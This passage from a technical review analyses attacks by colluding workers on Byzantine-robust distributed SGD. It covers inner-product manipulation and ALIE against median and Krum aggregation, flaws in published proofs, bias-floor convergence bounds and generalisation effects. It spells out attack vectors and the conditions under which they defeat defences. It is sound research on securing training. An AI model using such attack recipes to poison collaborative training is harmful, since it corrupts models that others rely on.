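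Xie and colleagues therefore propose a revised definition of tolerance. A rule is tolerant if, whatever the colluders send,

⟨∇f, E[G]⟩ ≥ 0.

The revised definition resembles one from 2017, in which Blanchard and colleagues required a positive inner product. They could prove that Krum met this requirement only when the gradient was large relative to the noise, and the revised definition makes no such exception. However, it is weaker in another respect because it allows an inner product of zero. A server that ignores its workers and always outputs zero satisfies it, and as Yin and colleagues remark, such a server is immune to attack but learns nothing. The definition is therefore more useful for showing that a rule fails than for guiding the design of one.

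### The attack, and what it does to a plain average

Let ḡ be the average of the n − m honest gradients. Every colluder sends

u = −εḡ,

where ε is a positive number that the attacker chooses. Xie and colleagues give the colluders full knowledge of the honest gradients. With identically distributed data, colluders could also estimate ḡ from their own batches, as in ALIE, at the cost of some extra noise.

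If the server takes a plain average, the result is

G = [(n − m) − εm]/n · ḡ.

If m of n workers collude and each sends −εḡ, where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients, the plain average points opposite to ḡ only if ε is greater than (n − m)/m. With 11 colluders among 25 workers, the threshold is 14/11, or about 1.27. At ε = 0.1 the plain average is about 0.52ḡ, so training continues at about half speed.

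### The median

Xie and colleagues illustrate the attack on the median with five numbers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two colluders send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, the lowest honest value, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

Their theorem covers the most favourable case for the attacker, in which the honest workers outnumber the colluders by one. If every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller in size than

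σ/√(n − m − 1),

with σ per coordinate, then the colluders can make the inner product of the true gradient and the expected median negative. With 12 colluders among 25 workers the threshold is 0.29σ. The proof treats each coordinate separately. If the true coordinate is positive, the colluders place their values below all the honest ones, and the median is the lowest honest value. The proof then takes from a 1971 paper by Hawkins an inequality that puts the expected lowest value at least σ/√(n − m − 1) below the mean.

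This step appears to be wrong. Such an inequality holds for any fixed list of numbers if it uses the list's own mean and standard deviation. The proof instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the distribution from which the workers draw, and a sample of 13 can have a far smaller spread than its distribution. For example, noise that equals +0.01 almost always and −99.99 once in 10,000 draws has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most samples of 13 contain no extreme value, and the expected minimum of 13 draws is only 0.12 below the mean. If the true gradient is 0.2, the theorem's condition holds, yet the expected lowest honest value is +0.08. With 13 honest workers among 25, the median can never fall below the lowest honest value, so the colluders cannot make its expected value negative. Noise that is large and positive once in a hundred draws gives a similar counterexample.

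With Gaussian noise, the conclusion holds by a wide margin. The lowest of 13 Gaussian draws lies on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, nearly six times the distance in the theorem. Colluders who know the sign of a coordinate can therefore reverse the expected median wherever the true gradient is smaller than 1.67σ. In the attack, they use the sign of the honest average, which may differ from the sign of the true gradient near zero. This weakens the attack slightly but does not stop it. When a true coordinate gₖ is close to zero and the colluders' values are well outside the honest range, the expected median under Gaussian noise is about −3.8gₖ.

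Having nearly half the workers collude matters much more than the flaw in the proof. Five colluders among 25 can push the median only about 0.31σ below the mean, so they can reverse only coordinates with a gradient smaller than that. Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median also doesn't cover twelve colluders among 25. It requires the colluding fraction, plus one term that grows with the number of parameters and another for skewness, to stay below one half. Twelve of 25 is 0.48, which leaves only 0.02 for both terms, far too little for a neural network on 25 workers.

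### Krum

Against Krum, the colluders need to send values close to the honest ones, and much of their advantage comes from sending identical values. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three colluders each send −0.1, so ε is about 0.46. Krum scores each value by its four nearest neighbours.

| Value | Sent by | Krum score |
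|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | three colluders | 0.0244 |
| 0 | honest | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | honest | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | honest | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | honest | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | honest | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | honest | 0.4320 |

A colluder's four nearest neighbours are two at distance zero and the values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. Krum outputs −0.1. The average of the nine numbers is +0.11 and their median is +0.02, so either of those rules would have moved the parameter in the right direction.

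A large ε fails in the same example. If the colluders send −0.3, the two honest neighbours counted in their score are much farther away, and the score rises to 0.192. The value 0.14 still has four honest neighbours close by and a score of 0.106, so Krum outputs 0.14. Krum selects the colluders' value only down to about −0.22, where ε is just over 1.

The theorem for Krum again assumes the smallest honest majority that the rule allows, n − 2m = 3. If h workers are honest, there are h − 3 colluders, and each Krum score uses h − 2 neighbours. Xie and colleagues assume that every honest gradient lies within ‖ḡ‖ of the honest average, and that any two honest gradients are at least ε‖ḡ‖ apart. The proof compares two scores.

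1. A colluder has h − 4 copies of itself at distance zero and needs two honest neighbours. Each of those lies at most (2 + ε)‖ḡ‖ away, so the colluder's score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖ḡ‖².
2. An honest gradient has h − 2 neighbours, and each of them, honest or not, is at least ε‖ḡ‖ away. Its score is at least (h − 2)ε²‖ḡ‖².

The colluder's score is lower if

h > 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then outputs −εḡ, whose inner product with the true gradient is negative on average. The argument is sound, but it requires more than 20 honest workers at ε = 1 and more than 884 at ε = 0.1. Xie and colleagues' experiment had 14. With that number, the theorem applies only if ε is between 1.38 and about 1.47, and they tested no value in that range. Above the upper limit, the honest gradients cannot be far enough apart and still lie within ‖ḡ‖ of their average. In one dimension the conditions can never all hold,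 because so many values do not fit into the allowed interval at the required spacing, so the theorem does not cover the nine-number example either. Xie and colleagues do say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Their advice to choose a small ε does not follow from the theorem, in which a smaller ε demands more workers. The proof is pessimistic for the attacker because it allows honest gradients to be as little as ε‖ḡ‖ apart. In a model with many parameters they are much farther apart than that. The Gaussian calculation that gave Krum's limit for ALIE, with S again standing for the total noise variance, describes this case better. With 11 colluders among 25 workers, each score counts 12 neighbours. A colluder has ten copies at distance zero and two honest neighbours, for a score of about

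2[(1 + ε)²‖∇f‖² + S].

An honest gradient whose neighbours are all honest scores 12 × 2S = 24S. If colluders are among its nearest neighbours, its score is lower, but still higher than theirs. Krum therefore picks a colluder as long as (1 + ε)‖∇f‖ is less than √11, or about 3.3, times the total noise σ√d. The next table gives the limit on the gradient's length, adjusted for the noise in the honest average that the colluders copy. It also compares the update from Krum when it picks a colluder with the update from a plain average.

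| ε | Krum picks a colluder if ‖∇f‖ is below | Krum's update | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 × total noise | −0.1ḡ | 0.52ḡ |
| 0.5 | 2.2 × total noise | −0.5ḡ | 0.34ḡ |
| 1 | 1.6 × total noise | −ḡ | 0.12ḡ |
| 10 | 0.14 × total noise | −10ḡ | −3.84ḡ |

A small ε gets past Krum at almost any stage of training, though it moves the model uphill slowly. A large ε would do more damage per round but succeeds only when the gradient is nearly zero. The attack on Krum also depends less on how many workers collude than the attack on the median does. At ε = 0.1, five colluders among 25 workers succeed if the gradient is shorter than about 1.1 times the total noise, and a single attacker succeeds if it is shorter than about 0.9 times the noise.

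Blanchard and colleagues proved that, under their condition, Krum's expected output has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so no attack can reverse the expected update. This contradicts the claim in Xie and colleagues' introduction that the attacks work on Krum even when the assumptions of the earlier papers hold. But the condition is extremely strict. With 11 colluders among 25 workers, it requires the gradient to be more than 58.6 times as long as the total noise. When the gradient is between 3 and 58.6 times as long as the noise, the idealised attack fails even though Krum has no guarantee. Later in their paper, Xie and colleagues make the more defensible point that training that converges well must eventually violate the condition.

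The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In the abstract of that version, Xie and colleagues (2020) still claim proofs and experimental support for breaking both rules. For the median, the experiments and the Gaussian calculation support the claim better than the proof does.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using batches of 50 images. The network had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. For comparison, they also ran plain averaging, the median and Krum without an attack. In each round of an attack, they replaced randomly chosen honest gradients with the malicious vector, 12 against the median and 11 against Krum. The colluding workers therefore changed from round to round, but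 this doesn't affect either rule because both treat gradients the same way regardless of who sent them.

In the experiments, training ran normally before the attack began, in one case for 100 epochs. This gave the model time to make progress, and it also favours the attacker, whose chances improve as the gradient gets shorter.

The experiments against the median used ε = 10, 0.1, 0 and −10. Training failed at both positive values and stalled at ε = 0, where the colluders send vectors of zeros. The median withstood ε = −10, but this is a weak test because the colluders then send ten times the honest average in the correct direction.

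Xie and colleagues were surprised that the median did so badly at ε = 0, and suggest that such vectors increase the variance of the updates. A more direct explanation is that, with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median of a coordinate is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Even if the true gradient in that coordinate is one standard deviation from zero, 13 Gaussian values include both signs about 89% of the time, and for smaller gradients they almost always do. Training stops because most parameters receive no update in most rounds.

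The same reasoning explains the failure at ε = 0.1. If at least one honest value lies beyond −0.1ḡₖ, the median is −0.1ḡₖ itself, and the parameter moves slowly in the wrong direction. A larger ε moves the median farther until it reaches the outermost honest value, after which increasing ε has no further effect. Small reversed gradients therefore break the median too, although large ones do it the most harm. This makes the common summary that large reversed gradients break the median and small ones break Krum slightly misleading.

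Xie and colleagues attacked Krum with ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. Krum failed at the three smaller values but resisted the attack at 10. This agrees with the calculated limits if the gradient's length in these runs stayed above about 0.14 times the total noise and, at least for much of the time, below 1.6 times. The main runs did not include smaller groups of colluders, so the results cover only attackers who control 44% to 48% of the workers. Xie and colleagues suggest that Bulyan may share Krum's weakness because it uses Krum as its first stage, but they did not attack Bulyan, which would allow at most five colluders among 25 workers.

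### Why earlier tests missed the weakness

Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a very similar attack. Their "omniscient" attacker also sent the opposite of the gradient, but scaled up to a large length, and Krum discarded it. In Xie and colleagues' terms, this attack used a large ε, the one setting in which Krum works. Scaling up the reversed gradient is a natural choice against plain averaging, where a larger vector always does more harm, but it makes the attack fail against a distance-based rule.

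Yin and colleagues tested the median by replacing each MNIST label y on the bad machines with 9 − y, so that 0 became 9. These machines then computed gradients in the normal way. Logistic regression trained with the median reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for plain averaging under the same attack and 88.0% for averaging without an attack. For a convolutional network, the figures were 87.4%, 77.3% and 94.3%.

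Xie and colleagues think the false labels probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones and so partly cancelled, whereas an effective attack puts all its values on one side. That may be so, but the tests also had very few bad machines, two among 40 in the first and one among 10 in the second. With Gaussian noise and many workers, colluders in those proportions could move the median by only about 0.07σ and 0.14σ, even with perfectly chosen values, so the tests would probably have given reassuring results against IPM too.

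### The directions of ALIE and IPM

IPM shows that a reversed gradient, which *A Little Is Enough* mentions as a conspicuous attack, is easy to spot only when it has a large norm. It still pushes the model in quite a different direction from ALIE.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the honest average is (1, −1), and the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. ALIE with z = 1 and a negative sign subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates and sends (0.5, −1.5). The inner product of this vector with the honest average is 2, the same as that of the honest average with itself. IPM with ε = 0.1 sends (−0.1, 0.1), whose inner product with the honest average is −0.2. ALIE's shift keeps the same sign in every coordinate throughout training, so if the honest average in a later round is (−1, 1), ALIE again subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates. IPM multiplies the current honest average by −ε,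 so in that round it sends (0.1, −0.1).

In a large model, a shift with the same sign everywhere is nearly at right angles to most gradients. If the signs of the gradient's coordinates are mixed at random, their sum is typically about as large as ‖∇f‖. The inner product of the true gradient and the ALIE vector is then roughly

‖∇f‖² ± zσ‖∇f‖.

The inner product can turn negative only if the whole gradient is shorter than z times the noise in a single coordinate. With a million parameters and z = 1, the gradient would have to be a thousand times shorter than the total noise. By contrast, inner-product manipulation (IPM) with ε = 0.1 can reverse Krum's output when the gradient is three times longer than the total noise.

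The attacks also differ in how their size depends on the gradient. ALIE's shift has length zσ√d however short the gradient becomes, while IPM's vector, when used against Krum, shrinks along with the honest average. Against the median, IPM with a large ε combines features of both attacks. The outermost honest value sets the size of the shift, about 1.67σ with 13 honest workers, and the current gradient sets its sign.

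ALIE can therefore pass Xie and colleagues' test in almost every round. When Krum outputs the ALIE vector, the vector's inner product with the true gradient is usually positive, so to first order each update should reduce the loss. Yet the CIFAR-10 model that Baruch and colleagues trained with Krum lost two thirds of its accuracy under this attack. Steady descent requires a non-negative inner product in each round, but this condition does not limit an error perpendicular to the true gradient that recurs in the same direction.

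## Why does bounding the error of each step not protect the whole training run?

The guarantees for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum limit the error of a single round, and *A Little Is Enough* notes that the defences it attacked also handle each round separately. Noise from honest workers changes direction from round to round and largely cancels, but colluding workers can push in the same direction every time, so the errors they cause add up over thousands of rounds of training.

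### From one round to the whole run

Suppose the loss f is smooth with constant L, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance the parameters move. L is then an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. In round t the server's aggregate is

G = ∇f(wₜ) + bₜ + ξₜ.

The bias bₜ is the difference between the expected aggregate, given all earlier rounds, and the true gradient. The noise ξₜ is the rest of the aggregate's error, so its mean is zero. Any attack can be described this way. Let b bound the length of the bias, and let s² bound the variance of the noise in the aggregate, summed over all coordinates.

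1. Smoothness limits the loss after one update: f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ f(wₜ) − η⟨∇f(wₜ), G⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖G‖².
2. Average both sides over the noise. The expected aggregate is ∇f + bₜ, and its expected squared length is at most ‖∇f + bₜ‖² + s².
3. Rewrite the inner product as ⟨∇f, ∇f + bₜ⟩ = ½(‖∇f‖² + ‖∇f + bₜ‖² − ‖bₜ‖²). The expected loss after the update is then at most f(wₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f‖² − (η/2)(1 − Lη)‖∇f + bₜ‖² + (η/2)b² + (Lη²/2)s².
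4. If η is at most 1/L, the part containing (1 − Lη) can only lower the loss, so drop it. Add up the inequality over T rounds. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves the starting loss f₀ minus the final loss, and this is at most f₀ − f*, where f* is the lowest possible loss.

Dividing by ηT/2 gives

average of E‖∇f(wₜ)‖² over T rounds ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT) + b² + Lηs².

A longer run (larger T) shrinks 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT), and a smaller step size η shrinks Lηs². Training ten times as long with a third of the step size cuts both terms to about a third. The term b² depends on neither T nor η, so it stays the same.

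Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved a slightly more general version of this inequality and showed that b² cannot be improved. If the bias is a constant vector, the expected update is zero wherever the gradient is the exact opposite of the bias, and the squared gradient norm at those points is b². The inequality applies to the average over all rounds, not to the last model specifically. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) compares it with a weaker kind of result that bounds only the smallest gradient norm of the run.

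Not every bias creates a floor. In Ajalloeian and Stich's general version, part of the bias may grow and shrink with the gradient. Inner-product manipulation against a plain average creates only this kind of bias, because it just shortens or reverses the gradient, so the bias disappears when the gradient does. If the whole bias is of this kind and always shorter than the gradient, training still reaches a point with zero gradient, but more slowly. The robust rules have a worse problem because their bias depends on the noise in the honest workers' gradients, which remains when the gradient reaches zero.

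### Why more workers do not remove the bias

A rule with robustness coefficient κ keeps the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the honest average below κdσ². Because the honest average is unbiased, the aggregate's bias has length at most √κ · σ√d, where σ√d is the total noise of one worker's gradient. The coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum depend on the ratio m/(n − 2m), where m of the n workers collude. This ratio is the same for 10 colluders in 50 workers as for 100 in 500, and in both cases the limit on the trimmed mean's bias is 1.6 times the total noise of one worker's gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives a convergence bound in which the step-size term is divided by the number of honest workers but the floor, of order κdσ², is not.

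These are upper limits, but the actual bias also does not shrink as workers are added. If the noise is Gaussian and a fifth of 50 workers collude by placing their values above the honest ones, they shift the median by about 0.32σ per coordinate, while the median's own noise is about 0.20σ. With 5,000 workers and the same fraction colluding, the noise falls to 0.02σ but the shift is still 0.32σ.

With other kinds of noise, the bias can even grow with the number of workers. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* considers honest errors that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The median of an odd number of such values is always +1 or −1, however many workers there are. Without colluders, the two outcomes are equally likely and cancel over time. If a fifth of the workers collude and send +1 in every round, the median is +1 more often than −1. With 15 workers, including 3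 colluders, it is +1 in about 81% of rounds, which gives an average bias of 0.61. With 105 workers, including 21 colluders, it is +1 in about 99% of rounds, and the average bias is 0.98.

The same paper shows that the median can be biased even without colluders. In its example, values follow a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x of at least 1. The mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, so a server that takes the median underestimates the mean by 0.24, or 0.28 standard deviations, even with infinitely many workers. Using cases like this, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that on some simple convex problems, averaging converges to the best solution but the median and Krum do not, for any number of workers and without any attack. They add that the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to Gaussian.

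Larger batches reduce the bias, because the colluders hide it within the noise of individual workers, which shrinks as batches grow. Making the floor on the gradient norm ten times lower takes batches a hundred times as large. Larger batches also help only because the bias in these attacks is proportional to σ. In *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023), where the bias has a source other than sampling noise, the batch size divides the variance term of the descent inequality but does not affect the bias term.

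### A constant bias in a bowl-shaped loss

The simplest loss with a minimum is f(x) = μx²/2, a bowl with one parameter and curvature μ. Its gradient is μx. Suppose the colluders subtract a constant b from the aggregate in every round, as ALIE does when it shifts a coordinate by a fixed amount. The update is then

x ← x − η(μx − b),

and the parameter comes to rest where μx = b, at x = b/μ instead of 0. The loss at that point is b²/(2μ).

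With a bias of b = 0.4 and a curvature of μ = 0.01, the parameter settles at 40, where the loss is 8. With the same bias and a curvature of 1, it settles at 0.4, where the loss is 0.08. The gradient norm is 0.4 at both points, as the inequality predicts, but the first loss is a hundred times the second. When the curvature is lower, the parameter has to move farther before the gradient is large enough to balance the bias.

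The colluders can also do this without pushing in a constant direction. Against the median, IPM with a large ε pushes each parameter away from the minimum, whichever side it is on. If the push has strength b, the parameter settles at a distance b/μ from the minimum, and the excess loss is again b²/(2μ).

Adding a second parameter shows how an attack can pass a test on direction for many rounds and still do this damage. Suppose the loss is μ(x² + y²)/2 with μ = 0.01, training starts at x = 100 and y = 0, and the bias of 0.4 applies only to y. The bias is initially at right angles to the gradient. With η = 0.1 and no noise, x falls towards 0 while y rises towards 40. The loss starts at 50 and falls in each of the first 1,980 rounds or so, to a low of 6.9. Throughout those rounds, the inner product of the true gradient and the aggregate is positive, so the aggregate meets the requirement that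 Xie and colleagues proposed. The inner product then turns negative and the loss slowly rises to 8. Even if the server stopped when the loss was lowest, it would have a loss of 6.9, while unbiased training would have reduced the loss to about 1 by then and eventually to 0.

### Drift and noise on flat ground

Now suppose the loss is so flat that the gradient hardly matters. The bias moves the model by ηb in the same direction every round, so after T rounds it has drifted a distance ηbT. The noise moves it by about ηs per round in a random direction, and T independent random steps typically cover a distance of only ηs√T. The two distances are equal when

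T = (s/b)².

With a bias of b = 0.4 and noise of s = 4 in each round, and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the noise in a single round is ten times as large as the bias, but the accumulated drift from the bias is as large as the accumulated noise after 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Drift, ηbT | Typical distance due to noise, ηs√T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 40 |

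Real training runs are long enough for even a small bias to matter. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the workers together processed 1,250 images per round, so one pass over the 50,000 training images took 40 rounds and a hundred passes took 4,000. Over 4,000 rounds, a bias of only one sixty-third of the aggregate's noise moves the model as far as the noise does. ALIE's bias is far larger. When Krum outputs a colluder's vector with z = 1, the bias is σ in every coordinate, while the noise left in the colluders' estimate of the mean is 0.29σ if there are twelve of them, so the bias moves the model farther than the noise does from the first round.

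Curvature limits how long the pushes can accumulate. In the bowl above, each round shrinks earlier displacements by a factor of 1 − ημ, so the model's position depends mainly on the last 1/(ημ) or so rounds. With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 that is 1,000 rounds, ten times as many as the drift needs to match the noise. Once the model settles, the bias therefore adds 8 to the loss, while the noise adds about ηs²/4, or 0.4. Halving the step size halves the noise's contribution but doesn't change the bias's.

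When the bias is tiny and the curvature substantial, the noise hides the bias's effect. Ajalloeian and Stich ran gradient descent on a least-squares problem with ten parameters and very uneven curvature, at a fixed step size of 0.01. They added a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with noise of variance 0 or 1. The bias of 0.001 affected the final error only when there was no noise. This agrees with the inequality, since b² is one millionth for that bias, while Lηs² is 0.01 times L when the noise variance is 1. If L were 1, the bias term would be the larger of the two only at step sizes below one millionth. How serious a persistent bias is therefore depends on the step size, the curvature, and the size of the bias relative to the noise.

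### Krum's condition near a minimum

The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved for Krum in 2017 requires the gradient to be longer than C√d·σ. Their convergence theorem assumes something stronger, namely that

C√d · σ(w) ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖ · sin α

at every point w, for a fixed angle α below 90 degrees. The theorem also assumes that, far enough from the origin, the gradient points broadly outwards, so that descent pulls the model back in.

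Together these assumptions are very restrictive. A smooth loss that slopes upwards on all sides has a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The right-hand side of the condition is zero there, so σ must be zero too, which means every honest worker must compute the same gradient whichever batch it draws. That holds if the workers use the full dataset in every round, or if the model fits the training data so well that every example's gradient is zero. In ordinary training on small batches, the noise persists at the minimum, so the condition fails before the model gets there.

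A server could try to keep the condition true by enlarging the batches as training proceeds. In the one-parameter bowl with η = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, undisturbed training halves the gradient about every 690 rounds. Each time, the workers must quadruple their batch size to halve σ too. After ten halvings, or about 6,900 rounds, the batches would be about a million times their original size.

The bound becomes looser as the system grows, because C rises from 19.6 for 10 colluders among 50 workers to 167 for 100 among 500. This increase reflects the method of proof more than any real weakness. In the idealised Gaussian calculation, the largest ALIE shift that Krum accepts barely changes, from 1.27 standard deviations with 50 workers to 1.29 with 500.

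The inequality with bias leads to the same kind of nearly flat region that Blanchard and colleagues described. Krum's expected output always lies within C√d·σ of the true gradient, whether or not the condition holds, so the bias b is at most C√d·σ. The average squared gradient norm therefore eventually falls to about C²dσ² plus the noise term. For 12 colluders among 51 workers, this limit on b is about seventeen times the bias that the idealised ALIE attack achieves, so the theorem, though valid, gives little idea of how far training will get.

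### What a small gradient leaves open

Per-step bounds correctly predict that the gradient norm falls to a floor set by the bias. Xie and colleagues claim only that a bound on distance is not enough to secure training, not that the earlier theorems are wrong. How useful it is to reach the floor depends on what a small gradient implies about the model.

Some losses satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*) everywhere, so their gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value, f*. These include every strongly convex loss and some losses that are not convex. Under this condition, Ajalloeian and Stich proved that the loss settles within b²/(2μ) of the minimum, plus a noise term that shrinks with the step size. The bowl example gave the same excess loss, b²/(2μ). But the condition rules out plateaus and valley floors above the lowest loss, and neural network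 losses can have both.

Without such a condition, the loss can rise for as long as training lasts. Suppose the loss is a long, even slope with gradient 0.3, and a bias of 0.4 pushes the parameter uphill. With η = 0.1, the parameter climbs 0.01 per round and the loss rises by 0.003. After 100,000 rounds, the parameter has moved 1,000 units and the loss has risen by 300. The training run never violates the inequality, because the gradient norm stays at 0.3, below the floor of 0.4.

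A bias can also determine which solution training finds. The loss f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 has two valleys, at −1 and 1, separated by a ridge at 0. The slope from the left valley up to the ridge is at most 0.385. A constant bias of 0.38 to the right therefore leaves the parameter in the left valley, but a bias of 0.4 carries it over the ridge in about 200 rounds at η = 0.1, and it settles at about 1.16. The gradient norm never exceeds 0.4 on the way, and the final loss is only 0.03 above the minimum. If the right valley held a model that fits the training data but does badly on new images, the problem would not show up in the gradient or the training loss.

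El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack on Krum also led training to a bad solution, but it needed a large change to one coordinate, whereas a small bias is enough here. In this example, the difference between 0.38 and 0.4 decides the outcome, so the damage can be hard to predict from the size of the bias.

### Is the result a floor or divergence?

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that for any permutation-invariant method, there is a problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a multiple of δ times the total noise variance, divided by the curvature μ. The abstract says that attackers who coordinate their pushes across rounds can eventually cause "divergence", a word that later papers often repeat. Divergence ordinarily means that the parameters or the loss grow without limit, but for a fixed μ the theorem only puts a floor under the error. Karimireddy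 and colleagues note that the error becomes unbounded as μ decreases, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the result more accurately as a non-zero error that remains even after infinite time.

The next table shows the difference for the bowl. Here b is still 0.4 and η is still 0.1, the parameter starts at the minimum, and there is no noise.

| Curvature μ | Resting point | Loss at rest | Loss after 1,000 rounds |
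|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 0.0001 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.08 |

As the curvature approaches zero, the loss at rest grows without limit, but so does the time needed to reach it. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter in the flattest bowl has moved about 40 units, which adds almost no loss because the bowl is so flat. For a run that starts at the minimum, the loss is largest at an intermediate curvature, where it is about 0.2 · b²ηT, or 3.3 in this example. The loss in a bowl can therefore grow without limit only if the curvature approaches zero and training continues indefinitely.

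The effect of IPM on Krum also levels off, because Krum selects the reversed gradient only while the true gradient is small enough relative to the noise. The loss rises until the gradient exceeds that limit. Krum then selects honest gradients again and the loss falls, so the model hovers near the point where the gradient reaches the limit.

Training can diverge if the loss has a maximum slope and the bias exceeds it. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of the Huber loss, which is a parabola between −1 and 1 and a straight line outside, with slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right. If the bias pushes to the right with strength 2, no slope is steep enough to stop it, and the parameter moves right forever at any step size. With a bias of 0.5, the parameter would come to rest at 0.5, where the slope cancels the bias. The Huber loss is convex, so divergence does not require a complicated loss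 landscape.

The example assumes a bias of constant strength everywhere, but colluders can't always produce one, because they can shift an aggregate only in proportion to the disagreement among honest workers. If the honest gradients all approach the same value as the model moves away, σ shrinks, the colluders can no longer hide a large enough bias, and the drift stops. A small-bias attack therefore causes divergence only if the honest noise stays large relative to the slope however far the model drifts.

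The ALIE experiments cannot show whether a model settles down or keeps getting worse after its accuracy peaks, because they report its highest accuracy, which is the same in either case.

### Damage on new data

Everything so far concerns training loss, but a model's value lies in how well it handles examples it has not seen. Its generalisation error is the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that colluders can increase this error in a way that convergence bounds do not capture.

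They use a quantity called uniform stability. Train the model twice, on two datasets that differ in a single honest example, and compare the two results on any test example. If the expected losses never differ by more than some number, the generalisation error is at most that number too. Suppose each honest worker holds N examples and no example has a gradient longer than K. With a rule of robustness coefficient κ, Boudou and colleagues prove the following limits:

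- for a convex loss, 2ηK²T · (√κ + 1/((n − m)N));
- for a strongly convex loss with curvature at least μ, (2K²/μ) · (√κ + 1/((n − m)N)).

Their κ compares the squared error with the honest variance in the direction where that variance is largest, so it is a stricter measure than the one used above. Since that variance is at most K², the bias b is at most K√κ. Substituting b into the limits turns the √κ terms into 2K times the drift ηbT and 2K times the resting distance b/μ. The factor of 2 covers the case where the two runs drift in opposite directions, and K converts distance into loss. The attack's effect on generalisation therefore grows throughout the run unless the loss has curvature to oppose the drift, in which case the effect levels off.

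Boudou and colleagues also prove that the convex limit has the right order of growth when between a third and just under half of the workers collude. Their proof concerns SMEA, a rule that averages the group of n − m gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. One instance of their construction has 15 workers, five of them colluding, and a model with one parameter. Five honest workers always send K and the other five always send −K, so the true gradient is zero and the parameter should not move. The colluders each send 2K. The ten values K and 2K have a variance of K²/4, whereas the ten honest values have a variance of K². SMEA therefore averages the colluders with the honest workers who sent K, and the server moves the parameter by 1.5ηK in every round.

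Now suppose each worker holds one example, and one honest worker's example is replaced so that it sends 0 instead of K. The colluders see the change and switch to sending an enormous value. SMEA discards it and averages the ten honest gradients, which gives −K/10, so the parameter moves slowly in the opposite direction. After T rounds, changing one of the ten honest examples has left the two models 1.6ηKT apart.

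Colluders who can only falsify their training data, as in Yin and colleagues' test with reversed labels, cannot do this because they must commit to a dataset beforehand and their gradients are subject to the same limit K as everyone else's. For this weaker attack, Boudou and colleagues replace √κ in the convex limit with m/(n − m) and show that this too is the right order. They also construct a problem in which the generalisation error is exactly proportional to the instability. On that problem, the error from arbitrary gradients exceeds the error from the worst falsified data by a factor of order (n − m)/√(m(n − 2m)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the workers collude and exceeds √n/2 when almost half do.

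Convergence bounds show no such gap between falsified data and arbitrary gradients. These bounds depend on how accurately the server estimates the direction of descent in each round, and in the worst case both attacks harm that estimate equally. Stability, by contrast, depends on how far apart two whole runs can end up.

The construction is artificial because its loss is a straight line with no minimum, the honest workers hold opposite data, and the colluders react to the replacement of a single example. Boudou and colleagues checked the result by simulating this problem with 15 workers and one to seven colluders, who adjusted their values to stay within the range that SMEA selects. The colluders caused a larger generalisation error than the worst falsified data in every case, even when fewer than a third of the workers colluded. There is no matching proof for these smaller groups, and it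 is not known whether the gap is a constant factor or grows with the size of the system.

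## Can any rule that sees only the current round remove the bias?

The median and Krum leave a bias in every round, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed that no method in a broad class can avoid such a bias. These methods, which they call permutation-invariant, give the same output when the gradients are reshuffled among the workers, separately in each round. Such a method may use everything the server has received since training began, as long as it ignores which worker sent what.

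The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this class. So do some methods that use earlier rounds. Averaging the server's past aggregates is permutation-invariant, because it smooths out noise without linking any gradient to its sender. Karimireddy and colleagues' own rule, centred clipping, starts from the previous round's aggregate and limits how far each new gradient can move it. It is also permutation-invariant, and the model trained with it lost much of its accuracy when they attacked it with ALIE on CIFAR-10.

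Their theorem assumes δn ≥ 4(1 + log T), where T is the number of rounds and the logarithm is natural. For every permutation-invariant method there is then a strongly convex problem with curvature μ on which the final model x̂ satisfies

E[f(x̂)] − f* ≥ c · δσ²/μ

for some constant c. Here σ² is the total noise variance of one honest gradient. The problem in the proof has a single parameter, so the total and the per-coordinate variance are the same.

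### Two worlds with the same numbers

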